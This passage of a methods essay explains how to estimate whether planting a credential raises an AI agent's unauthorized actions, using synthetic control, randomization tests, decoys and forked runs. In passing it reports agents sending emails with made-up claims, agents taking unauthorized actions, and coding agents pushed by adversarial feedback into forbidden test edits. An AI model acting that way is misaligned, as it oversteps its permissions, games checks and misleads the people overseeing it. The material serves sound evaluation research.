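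This model suits an agent whose rate wanders like a random walk, a case where the straight-line projection gave misleading results. Its intervals widen the further it predicts, as they should. The predictors can be series other than agents' rates, and the number of customer orders per block could work well if the temptation doesn't affect it. Brodersen and colleagues assume that the intervention doesn't affect the predictors and that their relation to the treated series stays the same.

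The flexible slope can make long predictions useless because, as Brodersen and colleagues warn, the intervals are often implausibly wide. They suggest a version in which the slope tends to return to a long-term average. Forty noisy blocks contain little information about how fast the slope changes, so the analyst's starting assumptions would strongly influence the width of the interval. The model is better for the first day or two after the injection than for the average over ten days.

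### Testing the gap over time

With few donors, the analyst can compare the later gaps with the same run's earlier gaps instead of with placebo runs. Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2017), in *An Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Method for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls*, developed a test of this kind. To test whether the credential had no effect at all on the shop agent, the analyst would:

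1. Choose the weights using all 60 blocks, since without an effect the later blocks are as informative as the earlier ones.
2. Calculate the gap in each block, and the average size of the gaps in the last 20 blocks.
3. Move the whole series of gaps along by one block, with the last one going to the front, and calculate the average for the last 20 positions again.
4. Repeat this for all 60 possible positions, including the original one. The p-value is the share of positions with an average at least as large as the original.

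To test an effect of 0.5 points, the analyst first subtracts 0.5 from the agent's outcome in each later block. The confidence interval is the set of effects that the test does not reject. It is important to fit the weights on all 60 blocks, because in simulations with 19 baseline periods, Chernozhukov and colleagues found far too many false positives when they fit the weights on the baseline alone.

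The smallest possible p-value is 1/60, even with two donors, and the researcher doesn't need to have chosen the treated run at random. Moving the whole series keeps neighboring gaps together, which preserves most of the autocorrelation. If the gaps are independent, the analyst can shuffle them freely and get finer p-values.

But the 60 positions provide less evidence than 60 independent ones would. Only three stretches of 20 blocks fit into the run without overlapping, so a slow swing in the agent's behavior could easily make the last one look unusual. The method is intended for cases where the period after the event is short compared with the baseline, so testing only the first four blocks after the injection would suit it better. That would give 44 positions and a smallest possible p-value of 0.023.

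The test is also valid only if the noise is the same before and after the injection. But sampling noise grows with the share of unauthorized actions, which rose in the donors as well, so the later gaps would be larger on average even if the credential had no effect. Dividing each gap by the noise expected at that block's share would correct this. Averaging the signed gaps instead of their absolute values would also help.

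### The freedom to search for a specification

In each of these methods, the analyst has many choices to make, including which donors to use, which blocks to match and which other characteristics, if any, to match on. The study of California, for example, matched cigarette sales in three separate years, along with income, cigarette prices, beer consumption and the share of young people. For the shop agent, the analyst could match on the total number of actions and the share of each type of task.

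Ferman, Pinto and Possebom (2020), in *Cherry Picking with Synthetic Controls*, studied how often a researcher who can choose among seven common specifications could find a false effect. With 12 baseline periods and a 5% test, the chance that at least one of the seven showed a false effect was as high as 14%. It was still about 13% with 400 baseline periods, so a longer run would not solve the problem.

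Some of these choices are easy to overlook, such as how the software weights the characteristics it matches on. Pickett and colleagues point out that the most popular package sets these weights differently by default in R and Stata, so two analysts with the same data could get different results.

The software's results can also depend on how the analyst enters categories. The shares of purchasing, bookkeeping and customer service add up to 100%, so the analyst would normally leave one out. The choice doesn't matter in an ordinary regression, but it can change the weights in synthetic control, because the software uses the size of the regression coefficients to set each characteristic's importance. In a three-category example by Pickett and colleagues, the importance of an unrelated characteristic was 28%, 46% or 25%, depending on which category they left out.

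Pickett and colleagues ran simulations based on data from Alaska and advise against settling such questions by picking the specification with the lowest RMSPE before the injection. They also reject the idea that a close match on the outcome makes it unnecessary to match on other characteristics. The shop example shows why a low RMSPE is a weak guide. Missing all of the agent's drift raised the RMSPE by only about a tenth, and a specification with more freedom can easily make up that difference by fitting noise.

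For the shop agent, a simple main specification would match on the outcome in all 40 baseline blocks and on no other characteristics. The analyst could record it before the injection, together with the software version and the placebo statistic. A table of results from the other reasonable specifications would show how much the 0.7 points depend on the choice of specification.

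## Events that coincide with the injection

The donors had no credential, yet after block 41 their weighted average rate of unauthorized actions was 0.775 points above the line projected from the shop agent's own baseline. Unless this is noise, something besides the temptation was raising the rate in several runs at once, possibly an event that occurred near the injection.

### What can change at the same moment

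A long-running agent depends on a model, tools, a memory, a schedule and often on other agents and people. Any of these can change on the day of the injection. The AI Village's public timeline, kept by its operator AI Digest, shows how often such changes occur. On July 18, 2025, the agents' working day grew from two hours to three, and they got a new goal. On August 18, three agents joined and the group got another new goal. On September 8, Claude Opus 4 left as the next goal began. From April to mid-November, the longest stretch without a recorded change in goals, members or hours was 27 days, so a 30-day run like the shop agent's could not have fit between two changes.

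Some events happen inside the agent's memory. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, describes one from context compaction, when software shortens an agent's notes to save space. Gemini 3.1 had noted some online threads to avoid because the agents in them were only talking to each other. After compaction, the note had become a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". An agent that later reads such a note might act differently even though nothing outside its memory has changed.

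People can also interfere. According to a Claude-written summary on the timeline, visitors fooled the agents with stories about surging squirrel stocks during the merchandise competition. The operators' interventions are harder to deal with because they often respond to the agents' behavior. Tekofsky's review of 2025 reports that Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of them containing made-up claims, and that incidents like this led the team to change the agents' guidance. If misbehavior falls after such a change, the cause may be the new guidance or the end of an unusually bad week.

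| Event | Other runs it usually reaches |
|---|---|
| Update to a model or tool | All runs using the same version |
| Context compaction | None, since each run compacts at its own time |
| Agent joining or leaving | None outside the team |
| Changed working hours | All runs on the same schedule |
| Outage | All runs using the failed service |
| Human visitors | Usually none |
| Experimenter's intervention | Usually none |

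An event is coincident only if it would have happened without the temptation, and some of these events may be consequences of it. If the agent reads hundreds of files in search of more credentials, its context fills up sooner and compaction comes earlier. If the owner notices a strange payment and restricts the agent's tools, the temptation caused that restriction too. The analyst should not subtract the influence of such events, because it is part of the temptation's effect.

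### Six rule changes on Moltbook

*Form Without Function* treats the six changes to Moltbook's instruction files as natural experiments, comparing up to seven days before each change with up to seven days after. The table gives the main difference for each change.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Main difference between the windows |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | None visible |
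| February 5 | Agents fetch instructions every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Median wait for a post's first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds |
| February 8 | Caps on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| February 14 | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Crypto posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| February 25 | Math puzzle before a post becomes visible, and looser rules on following others | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
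| About March 1 | Rewritten checklist | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

The study concludes that hard constraints change agents' behavior immediately, while agents ignore advice until it becomes a step in their checklist. This is plausible for agents whose software tells them to carry out the checklist. But comparing simple before-and-after windows can't isolate the effect of each change, and several of the differences have other likely explanations.

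#### January 31 and February 5

The data begin on January 27, so the first change, the comment limit, has only four days of baseline. The period after it also includes the shutdown between the security breach and the restart on February 3. *The Moltbook Illusion* reports that the shutdown lasted about 44 hours and dates it to both January 31 and February 1, though the later date fits that duration better. The lack of a visible effect is therefore weak evidence about whether the comment limit worked.

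The restart also changed which agents were active, because all of them needed new access tokens. *The Moltbook Illusion* treats irregular posting times as a sign of human prompting, and finds them in 87.7% of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9% overall. It concludes that human-operated agents came back first, but elsewhere says that automated agents did, because they needed no manual setup. These claims contradict each other, but under either one the windows around February 5 compare different mixtures of agents. Of 629 early authors with regular posting times, 474 posted nothing in the later part of the study.

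Also on February 5, four accounts that apparently worked together posted 118,199 comments, mostly on new posts. That many comments could easily affect how long posts wait for a first comment, regardless of any effect from the new interval.

#### February 8

The comment totals suggest that something besides the caps was happening when new agents' activity fell by 88%. The 24,478 agents that joined in the week before made about 29 comments each on their first day, or roughly 713,000 in total. The platform received 2.2 million comments on a single day that week, so most of them must have come from agents that had been there longer. By February 11 and 12, all agents combined were making fewer than 10,000 comments a day, which means that older agents had nearly stopped commenting too, even though the caps did not cover them.

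These totals are rough, since *The Moltbook Illusion* collected only 447,043 comments in two weeks. The caps also may not have been fully enforced. They allowed three posts in the first 24 hours, but new agents averaged 3.57 on their first day.

#### February 14

Crypto posts in the main community fell by 83% after the ban, but their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. The week before the ban included a surge on February 11 and 12, when agents wrote up to 148,897 posts a day across the platform, and none of the six changes happened on those days.

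The other posts in the same community can serve as a control because the ban did not apply to them. The reported shares imply that these posts fell by 79%, from about 35,300 to 7,500 a day. If crypto posts had fallen by the same proportion, there would have been about 5,100 a day instead of 4,167. By this comparison, the ban removed about 18% of the crypto posts that would otherwise have appeared. Even this estimate could be too high if some agents replaced crypto posts with posts on other topics, because those replacements would have made the control fall less.

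The ban may also have worked slowly. In the week before February 25, crypto's share was down to 15.1%. The seven-day window would have missed most of a delayed effect, but the share may also have fallen because agents that posted a lot about crypto left for other reasons.

#### February 25 and March 1

The February 25 update introduced the puzzle and relaxed the rules on following at the same time, so no analysis of that date alone can separate their effects. Posts more than doubled, and crypto's share of the main community rose from 15.1% to 53.1%. The study's suggestion that the looser rules contributed is reasonable but untested. The later window also includes the first days of March, when the rewritten checklist may already have been in use.

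The study dates the rewrite to about March 1 but splits the data at March 5, when an internet archive first captured the new file. Up to four of the seven "before" days may therefore have come after the change. Six of the seven also appear to fall in the "after" window for February 25. If that week was unusually busy for some other reason, it would exaggerate both the rise after February 25 and the fall after the rewrite.

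Because the windows overlap, their totals help date the fall. If the windows run from February 25 to March 3 and from February 26 to March 4, their totals imply that March 4 had about 15,700 more posts than February 25. If February 25 was also close to the previous week's average, March 4 had nearly 28,000 posts, far above the later average of 17,616. Most of the fall would then have come after March 4, which is surprisingly late for agents that fetch their instructions every half hour.

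The rewrite also provides only weak evidence that agents do whatever the checklist says. It made replying to comments on one's own posts the top priority, but the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. It also included an instruction to upvote what they enjoyed, but the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

### Keeping an event log

A researcher can avoid some of these problems by recording events as they happen. For each event, the log should give the time, the runs it reached, and whether it would probably raise or lower the outcome. Software can record model versions, outages and compactions automatically. Whoever records the rest should not know the outcome scores, which is easy to arrange if the judge scores the actions only after the run.

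This matters because an analyst who looks for an explanation after seeing the result will nearly always find one. Between August 13 and November 3, 2025, every day except September 12 to 18 was within three days of a change on the AI Village's timeline. In almost any week, an analyst could have used one of these changes to explain away a jump, or ignored it if they liked the result.

A log helps the researcher avoid known events, such as a scheduled new goal, although only random timing keeps the researcher from favoring convenient moments. A log can't reveal events that nobody noticed. The AI Village's timeline has no entry for when the chat was closed to human visitors, which could have affected the agents more than many of the changes it does list. A log also doesn't show how large an event's effect was, so the researcher needs a comparison to estimate it.

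### Adding a control series

*Comparative interrupted time series* analysis repeats the before-and-after comparison on a second series that did not receive the intervention. *How Do You Know Which Health Care Effectiveness Research You Can Trust?* describes an effort in which researchers asked respected doctors to recommend better heart attack drugs to their colleagues. Use of the recommended drugs increased and use of a riskier drug fell, but the same thing happened in hospitals that were not part of the effort. Without data from those hospitals, the effort would have seemed successful.

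Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2018), in *The use of controls in interrupted time series studies*, argue that a control, like a good donor, should be exposed to the same outside events as the treated series but unaffected by the intervention. Each series has its own baseline, so the control doesn't have to resemble the treated series in every way. For an agent, the control could be a parallel run, a sub-agent that can't reach the credential, or a different outcome in the same run.

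Fry and Hatfield (2020), in *Do Birds of a Methodological Feather Flock Together?*, set out the calculation formally. In the general version, the analyst fits a line to each series before the intervention and extends both lines. The control's departure from its own line then becomes part of the treated run's counterfactual:

counterfactual in block *t* = treated run's extended line + (control's outcome − control's extended line)

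This assumes that a shared event would have changed both outcomes by the same number of points and that both baseline lines would have continued.

#### The three parts of the shop agent's increase

For the shop agent, the synthetic control can serve as the control series. Because the two match before the injection, both lines predict an average of 4.525% for blocks 41 to 60. The donors' actual average was 5.3% and the shop agent's was 6.0%, so the raw increase of 2.975 points has three parts:

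| Part | Calculation | Points | Actions in the later sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier drift, continued | 4.525 − 3.025 | 1.5 | 120 |
| Change shared with the donors | 5.3 − 4.525 | 0.775 | 62 |
| Remaining difference | 6.0 − 5.3 | 0.7 | 56 |
| Total | 6.0 − 3.025 | 2.975 | 238 |

If the donors are a fair comparison, the temptation can explain at most the last part. The middle part could be the effect of an event in block 41 or of a change in the drift rate that all the runs shared. An increase in the donors' drift from 0.05 to about 0.13 points per block would produce the same average.

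An event with a lasting effect would keep the donors 0.775 points above their line throughout, while a bend would put them about 0.4 points above it in the first ten blocks and 1.2 in the last ten. With independent noise, the difference between these two patterns is about 2.4 standard errors, so the data would often show which fits better. The 0.775 could also be partly chance, because its standard error is about 0.36. The remaining 0.7 is the same under either explanation if the event or bend would have affected the shop agent as much as the donors.

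#### How much to assume about the trends

*Are We in Control?* (Manca, Mackay and Lewsey, 2026) compares four ways of using a control series, in simulations based on a Scottish program in which police carried an antidote to opioid overdoses. One of the most robust was to subtract the control from the treated series and analyze the difference. Letting the difference follow a flexible curve over time reduced bias further when the two series had different trends. The simulated effect was always a sudden, lasting jump, so the results may not apply to effects that build up slowly.

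This flexibility makes the estimate less precise when the run is short. The standard error for the average gap is 0.28 under the assumption that the shop agent and its donors would have stayed level with each other. If the gap may have had its own linear trend, the analyst has to project that trend, which raises the standard error to 0.61 and gives a 95% interval of −0.5 to 1.9.

Assuming a constant gap can be worse than allowing for a trend when the gap was already changing. Fry and Hatfield reanalyzed a study of whether expanding public health insurance reduced repeat arrests in one US county, where the rate had already been moving away from the comparison county's. Using methods that allowed for this, they estimated a reduction of about two percentage points in the first month, which grew after that. Assuming a constant gap made the estimated effect 84% smaller at the midpoint of the later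 period. Manca and colleagues warn that tests often fail to detect such differences in trends, so a test that finds no difference in 40 noisy blocks shouldn't be taken as proof that there is none.

### Outcomes the temptation should not affect

When no other run is available, the researcher can use a second outcome from the same run, as with the ordinary posts on Moltbook. Like the stock-count mistakes described earlier, this outcome should not respond to the temptation, but it must respond to the suspected event. If the payment company changed its website in block 41, the share of failed page loads or repeated payment attempts might work. A jump in that outcome would confirm that the event reached the agent, while no change would make the website change a less likely explanation.

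Calculating the size of the event's effect from a control outcome is harder. If failed page loads double, unauthorized actions might rise by 0.2 points or by 2. The analyst could estimate the relation from website problems in the baseline, but there may not have been any.

The temptation may also affect the control outcome. Lopez Bernal and colleagues give the example of an effort to reduce prescriptions of one drug, with a similar drug as the control. Doctors may switch patients to the similar drug, which makes the effort look more effective than it was. An agent with a stolen credential might stop using the normal payment page, so it would have fewer failed page loads because of the temptation. The temptation is less likely to affect the number of customer orders, but that number would not respond to a problem with the website.

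### When the same event affects runs unequally

Donors can feel the same event and still be a poor guide to its size. Suppose the new payment website caused the entire 0.775-point rise in the donors, and the shop agent uses the site *k* times as much as they do. If the website's effect is proportional to use, the temptation's effect is:

average effect = 1.475 − 0.775*k*

With equal use, *k* is 1 and the effect is 0.7, as before. The effect falls to about 0.3 with 1.5 times as much use and disappears at 1.9 times. The researcher can calculate *k* from the runs' logs, using only blocks before the injection because the temptation could change how often the agent visits the site.

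A close match before the injection doesn't guarantee equal exposure. Spruk's October 2026 paper attributes this to a "silent factor", a shared influence that moves with other influences during the baseline and then diverges from them. If traffic on the payment site grows steadily for 20 days, an agent that uses the site heavily can follow the same path as one that rarely uses it but drifts faster for another reason. A synthetic control could use either as a donor, but once the site changes abruptly, only the heavy user is a good comparison.

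The resulting bias is:

bias in block *t* = *γ* × exposure gap × *rₜ*

The exposure gap is the treated run's exposure minus the weighted average of the donors' exposures. *rₜ* is the part of the shared influence that we can't predict from its earlier relation to the other influences. *γ* converts exposure into an effect on the outcome.

#### Diagnosing the problem

Spruk's main case is the tightening of sanctions on Iran in 2012, two years before the price of oil collapsed. A synthetic Iran made mostly from Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and Kazakhstan closely matched Iran's income before the sanctions. But oil income averaged 22.9% of Iran's output and 7.3% of the synthetic country's. Standard synthetic control estimated that sanctions reduced output per person by about 12% in 2012–15 and about 8% in later years. The later loss could instead reflect the fall in oil prices, because Iran depended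 more on oil than the synthetic country did.

The diagnosis uses the shared influence and the donors, but not the treated unit's later outcomes. The analyst first checks how well the donors' common movements predict the influence before the intervention. For oil, they explained 92% of the variation. The analyst then divides each later *rₜ* by the typical size of *rₜ* before the intervention. A ratio well above 2 or well below −2 is a warning. For oil, the ratio was between −6 and −11 from 2015 on.

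#### Correcting for exposure

The analyst can choose weights that match exposure as well as past outcomes, but only if the treated unit is within the donors' range. The most oil-dependent of Iran's 19 original donors was Kazakhstan, at 16.6%. Putting all the weight on Kazakhstan brought exposure as close as possible but ruined the match on past outcomes, increasing the average error before 2012 from 0.014 to 0.35 on a log scale.

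Spruk's alternative keeps the original weights and estimates from the donors how much each point of exposure mattered:

corrected effect = synthetic control estimate − *φ* × exposure gap

Here *φ* comes from a regression of the donors' later changes on their exposure, controlling for their earlier growth. The regression also includes Azerbaijan and Angola, which depend more on oil than Iran does. For 2018–24, *φ* was about −0.013 and the exposure gap was 15.5 points, so the correction changed the estimate from −0.089 to +0.109. The interval for the corrected estimate runs from −0.25 to 0.47 even before allowing for bias, and Spruk concludes that these comparisons can't determine the long-term effect. The loss of about 12% in 2012–15 remained after the correction.

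In simulations based on this case, the true later effect was −0.05. The table shows four of the 12 designs, each with 500 simulated datasets:

| Design | Bias, synthetic control | Bias, corrected | Typical error, synthetic control | Typical error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil has no effect on outcomes | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.030 | 0.058 |
| Treated unit more exposed than any donor | −0.159 | −0.003 | 0.166 | 0.063 |
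| Same, but the effect levels off at high exposure | −0.091 | 0.035 | 0.100 | 0.076 |
| A hidden event hits the treated unit unusually hard | −0.083 | −0.046 | 0.098 | 0.060 |

The correction works very well in the second design, which fits its assumptions. But it nearly doubles the typical error when there is nothing to correct, and it overcorrects when the effect of exposure levels off. In a harder design not shown here, where the treated unit was also unusual in other ways, the correction had twice the bias of ordinary synthetic control and about the same typical error.

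With nine donors, a researcher could estimate *φ* only very roughly. Spruk's regression has 21 countries and five coefficients, and two of the countries strongly influence the result. For the shop agent, the researcher could more realistically report each run's use of the payment site and show how the 0.7 points change with *k*.

None of these methods corrects for the part of an event that is specific to the treated run, so bias remains in the last row of the table. Spruk notes that the diagnosis can't detect this problem either. For the shop agent, a bitter dispute with a single customer could cause this bias. The best remaining evidence would be the content of the unauthorized actions after block 41. If most of the additional actions concern that customer's orders, the credential probably did not cause them.

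## Designing the injection so that the comparison is stronger

A researcher who plants a temptation can often choose its timing at random and run the same agent again without it, which a government usually can't do with a new law. These choices remove some of the assumptions that the earlier analyses needed, but the agent's memory and the outside world limit how much they help.

### Drawing the injection time at random

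In 1975, Edgington proposed a method for psychologists who study one person at a time, which Michiels and Onghena (2018), in *Randomized single-case AB phase designs*, explain and test. For the shop agent, it would work like this:

1. Before the run, list the blocks in which the injection could happen, such as blocks 31 to 50. This leaves at least 30 blocks before the injection and 11 from it onward.
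2. Choose a test statistic, such as the average share after the injection minus the average share before it.
3. Draw one of the 20 blocks by lottery and plant the credential there.
4. After the run, calculate the statistic for the block the lottery picked, then for each of the other 19 as if the injection had happened there.
5. The p-value is the share of the 20 results that are at least as large as the real one.

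With 20 admissible blocks, the lowest possible p is 1/20, or 0.05, which occurs when the real block gives the largest result. With 21 blocks the minimum is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.01. Michiels and Onghena give an invented example with 26 measurements and 21 possible starting points. Treatment begins at the 13th measurement, and the average rises by 4.07, from 2.0 to 6.07. No other starting point gives a difference that large, so p is 1/21.

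The calculation resembles the test with placebo dates, but here the lottery could have picked any of the other blocks, so the researcher knows the probability of each rank. A researcher with ten similar runs can also choose the treated run at random, which makes the ranking across donors valid too. Ten runs with 20 blocks each give 200 possible draws, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.005.

### What the test assumes

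Let Yₜ(s) be the outcome that block t would have if the injection happened in block s. The null hypothesis is:

Yₜ(s) = Yₜ(s′) for every block t and every pair of admissible injection blocks s and s′

The sharp null hypothesis is that the agent would have produced the same outcome in every block no matter when the injection happened. *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (Bojinov and Shephard, 2017) states this hypothesis for any sequence of treatments given to a single unit over time. If it is true, the researcher would have seen the same series under each of the other 19 draws, so the lottery is the only source of chance in the calculation.

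The test therefore needs no model of the agent's noise. The blocks don't have to be independent or normally distributed, and the agent's behavior can drift. Michiels and Onghena show that a straight trend adds the same amount to the difference in averages for every starting point. That amount is the slope times half the number of measurements, which for the shop agent is 0.05 × 60/2, or 1.5 points. In their ten-measurement example with a steady rise and no treatment effect, an ordinary *t* test gives p = 0.001, while the randomization test gives p = 1.

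The lottery also gives some protection against coincident events. Suppose the credential has no effect, but the payment company changes its website in block 41 and this permanently raises the agent's rate. The largest difference would probably be at block 41 whichever block the lottery picked, and the lottery had only a 1 in 20 chance of picking that one. The test would therefore rarely mislead over many experiments. If the lottery did pick block 41, the result of that run would still be wrong, and the researcher would need the event log or the donors to detect the error.

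The method requires the researcher to follow the lottery's result. Postponing the injection because the agent is behaving oddly that day would invalidate the test. Bojinov and Shephard do allow the probability of treatment to depend on past outcomes, but not on future ones. For example, the researcher could make an injection less likely after a bad day, but must fix the rule in advance and use the same probabilities in the test.

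A small p-value is evidence that the timing of the injection mattered in at least some blocks, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect. The null hypothesis is that the timing had no effect in any block, which is stricter than no effect on average. If the credential raised the rate by 2 points in half of the blocks and lowered it by 2 points in the other half, the average effect would be zero but the null hypothesis would be false. Bojinov and Shephard have a test for the hypothesis of no average effect, but it requires the researcher to randomize again in every period and works best with many periods.

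### The cost in power

The test has less power than a regression with the right assumptions. The table shows the difference in averages for several starting blocks if every block of the shop agent's run were exactly on its fitted line:

| Assumed start of the temptation | Average after minus average before |
|---|---|
| Block 31 | 2.48 |
| Block 36 | 2.68 |
| Block 40 | 2.90 |
| Block 41, the real one | 2.98 |
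| Block 42 | 2.90 |
| Block 46 | 2.64 |
| Block 50 | 2.43 |

The real block ranks first, but blocks 40 and 42 are only about 0.07 points behind. With independent noise of 1 point per block, the real block would rank first in roughly 60% of runs, while the segmented regression had about 85% power. If the agent needed six blocks to find the credential, the largest difference would probably be near block 47, and the test would nearly always miss the effect.

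In Michiels and Onghena's simulations, the test reached 80% power only for jumps of four standard deviations, and never with 30 measurements. Power also depended heavily on the statistic. With 60 measurements and a jump of that size, the difference in averages had 88% power when there was no trend, but only 52% when the baseline was rising and leveled off at the start of treatment. Comparing only the last three measurements before treatment with the first three after it had 94% and 96% power in the same cases. That statistic suits an agent likely to react at once. For slower reactions, the researcher can build an expected delay into the statistic before the run.

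Random timing also leaves the length of the baseline to chance. The standard error of the regression estimate is 0.68 points if the lottery picks block 31 and 0.45 if it picks block 50. I would still accept this for most single runs, because the researcher can report the regression estimate and use the lottery for the p-value.

### Withdrawing the temptation and planting it again

If the agent's rate rises when the credential appears, falls when it disappears and rises again when it returns, a coincidence is much less likely. Some of the standards that Michiels and Onghena review require a single-case experiment to introduce the treatment at least twice. The researcher can draw the dates of all three changes at random. With 60 blocks and at least ten in each of the four phases, there are 1,771 possible schedules, so p could be as low as 0.0006.

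The design works best when the treatment has little effect after it ends. Bojinov and Shephard analyzed a year of experiments at a hedge fund that randomly assigned trading orders to human traders or a computer algorithm. An order the algorithm has finished probably has little influence on the next one.

Withdrawing a planted credential may not undo its effect on the agent. The agent can copy the credential into its notes before the researcher deletes the file. The researcher could cancel the credential instead, but the agent may keep trying it or look for another. It may also have learned that nobody objects when it oversteps, or become suspicious because a file has vanished. Suppose the credential adds 2 points to the agent's rate, and 1.5 of them remain after the withdrawal. The rate then falls by only 0.5 points, and planting the credential again can't add much.

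Such carryover doesn't produce false positives, because under the null hypothesis there is no effect to carry over, but it makes a real effect harder to detect and its size harder to interpret. Erasing the agent's memory between phases would solve the problem, but the study would then be measuring a different agent, one without weeks of experience. So withdrawal is best reserved for temptations that expire naturally, such as a supplier's offer of a kickback on one order.

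Levin, Ferron and Gafurov (2023), in *Improved Randomization Tests for a Class of Single-Case Intervention Designs*, found that also randomizing the order of the phases can markedly increase power. For an agent that keeps notes, this would sometimes mean starting with the temptation and using a period after it as the baseline, and I wouldn't trust that baseline.

*Experimental Design When N Equals One* (2026) discusses designs that randomize a treatment repeatedly over time and can target cumulative or delayed effects. With enough small temptations, the researcher can randomize at each opportunity whether to present one. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) used this approach in a coding benchmark in *Knowing When to Intervene*. After an agent's failed submission, they randomly gave it either neutral feedback or adversarial feedback meant to push it into breaking its instructions. The adversarial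 feedback made forbidden edits to the tests more likely in certain situations, such as when the agent was nearly finished but faced contradictory tests.

Earlier feedback may influence everything the agent does later, but each new draw is still random given the history. This design most easily estimates the effect of one more piece of adversarial feedback when later feedback also stays random. Sawarni and colleagues need further modeling assumptions to estimate the effect of a single temptation followed by none. Their method also combines many short task attempts, so a single shop run would have to contain dozens of opportunities for the method to be usable.

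### Staggering the injection across sub-agents

The researcher can also give the temptation to several sub-agents at different times. Suppose the shop's four sub-agents each have a private folder, and the researcher plants a credential in one folder in block 25, another in block 33, and the last two in blocks 41 and 49. A change to the payment website would affect all the sub-agents that use it at once, whereas an effect of the credential should appear in each sub-agent after its own injection. Sub-agents that have not yet received a credential can serve as donors.

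If a lottery decides the order in which four sub-agents receive the injection, there are 24 possible orders and p can be as low as 0.042. Drawing each sub-agent's injection date independently from 20 blocks gives 160,000 possible schedules. Bouwmeester and Jongerling (2020), in *Power of a randomization test in a single case multiple baseline AB*, simulated how the power of such tests varies with autocorrelation, the number of participants, effect size and the overlap between participants' possible starting times.

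Interference between sub-agents is again the main difficulty. Suppose each of four credentials would raise its owner's rate by 2 points, but the first sub-agent mentions its credential in the team's chat and the other three rates rise by 1 point. Their own injections then add only 1 more, so the average jump is 1.25 points instead of 2. The test is still valid for the hypothesis that no credential affected anyone, but the estimate is too low. Staggering the injection across separate runs avoids most of this interference.

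### A decoy that is new but harmless

Random timing and staggering don't separate the effect of the temptation from the effects of other changes that happen at the same time. An unfamiliar file appears along with the credential. The agent may spend time reading it, lose track of its task and make more mistakes. Its context also gets longer. Any of these could raise the rate of unauthorized actions even if the agent isn't tempted.

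A decoy is a harmless item that is as new and noticeable as the temptation. For the credential, it could be a file in the same folder that lists a supplier's warehouse hours and has a similar name and the same length and format. If the agent's rate rises by 0.5 points after the decoy and 1.5 points after the credential, about 1 point comes from what the credential offers. The neutral feedback in the experiment by Sawarni and colleagues serves the same purpose. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, recommend testing claims about an agent's history in a similar way, by replacing part of the history with inert text of the same length and number of turns.

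If one run gets both the credential and the decoy, the order matters because the agent may be less surprised by the second file. A lottery can decide which comes first, but with two files the smallest possible p-value is 0.5. With 20 dates, the researcher could plant 19 decoys and one credential and let the lottery choose the credential's date, which lowers the minimum to 0.05. After many decoys, though, the agent might be so used to odd files that it no longer opens them. Comparing one credential and one decoy across several runs is usually better.

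A decoy must also not be a temptation itself, so a list of customers' home addresses would be a bad choice. A few short trials can show whether agents open both files about equally often.

### Forking a saved run

Forking the run can provide a much more direct comparison. The researcher saves the run just before block 41, restores it several times, plants the credential in half the copies, and lets them all continue.

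Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used this design in *SWE-Shift* to study how coding agents cope when something changes partway through a task. They saved each agent's visible history, workspace, tools and settings, along with the state of the controlling program. They then ran two continuations from that point, one unchanged and one with a change such as a colleague's edit or a revised goal. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the unchanged continuations and 25% of the changed ones. Because each pair shared everything up to the change, earlier differences between runs could not explain the gap, whereas they could in a comparison with donors.

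One pair of continuations per run isn't enough, because identical runs soon diverge. *RippleCP* (2026), which compares coding agents that resume after a failure with and without an extra saved checkpoint, reports that the difference within a pair can change sign when the pair is run again. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats each pair as one noisy measurement of a decision's value and averages over many. It also uses related random draws in both continuations, which reduces the noise.

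Suppose the researcher makes ten continuations of the shop run with the credential and ten without, and the average over blocks 41 to 60 varies between continuations with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The difference between the two groups has a standard error of 0.22 points, compared with 0.49 for the projected line. If the groups average 6.0% and 5.3%, the effect is 0.7 points, with an interval of about 0.2 to 1.2. The researcher doesn't have to assume how drift would have continued, because the ten continuations without the credential show it.

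A randomization test works here too, because the researcher can assign the credential to copies at random. Even with only six copies, three of which get the credential, there are 20 possible assignments, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05.

The whole distributions are worth comparing, as well as the averages. The ten tempted copies would also average about 6.0% if seven stayed at 5.3% and the other three rose to 7.6%. In that case, most copies would ignore the credential and a few would go badly wrong, which could matter more to the shop's owner than the average.

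Forks also solve the earlier problem with splitting a series at exposure. The researcher can save the run when the agent opens the folder, then give some copies the credential and others the decoy. The copies have the same history up to that moment, so an agent's tendency to search folders can't create a difference between them. The result applies to moments when the agent has already decided to look.

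### Checking that the copy matches the run

A saved state must include more than the agent's conversation. *When, Which, and What to Fork* (2026), a study of coding agents, points out that restoring only the transcript does not restore file edits. A shop agent restored this way might remember placing an order that is missing from the shop's database. RippleCP's checkpoints contain the files and what the agent can see, but not running processes or open tool sessions. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, checks recorded tool outputs, database values and fingerprints of the state before the agent may act.

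Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed that even such checks can miss something. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment where tools failed at random, 5% of the time in one condition and 20% in another. A fixed program chose the actions instead of a language model, so the agent itself added no randomness. They then counted how many continuations differed from the original, live run:

| Continuation compared with the live run | 5% failures | 20% failures |
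|---|---|---|
| New run from the start with the same random seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Saved copy, restored | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Saved copy, restored with the position of the random stream | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

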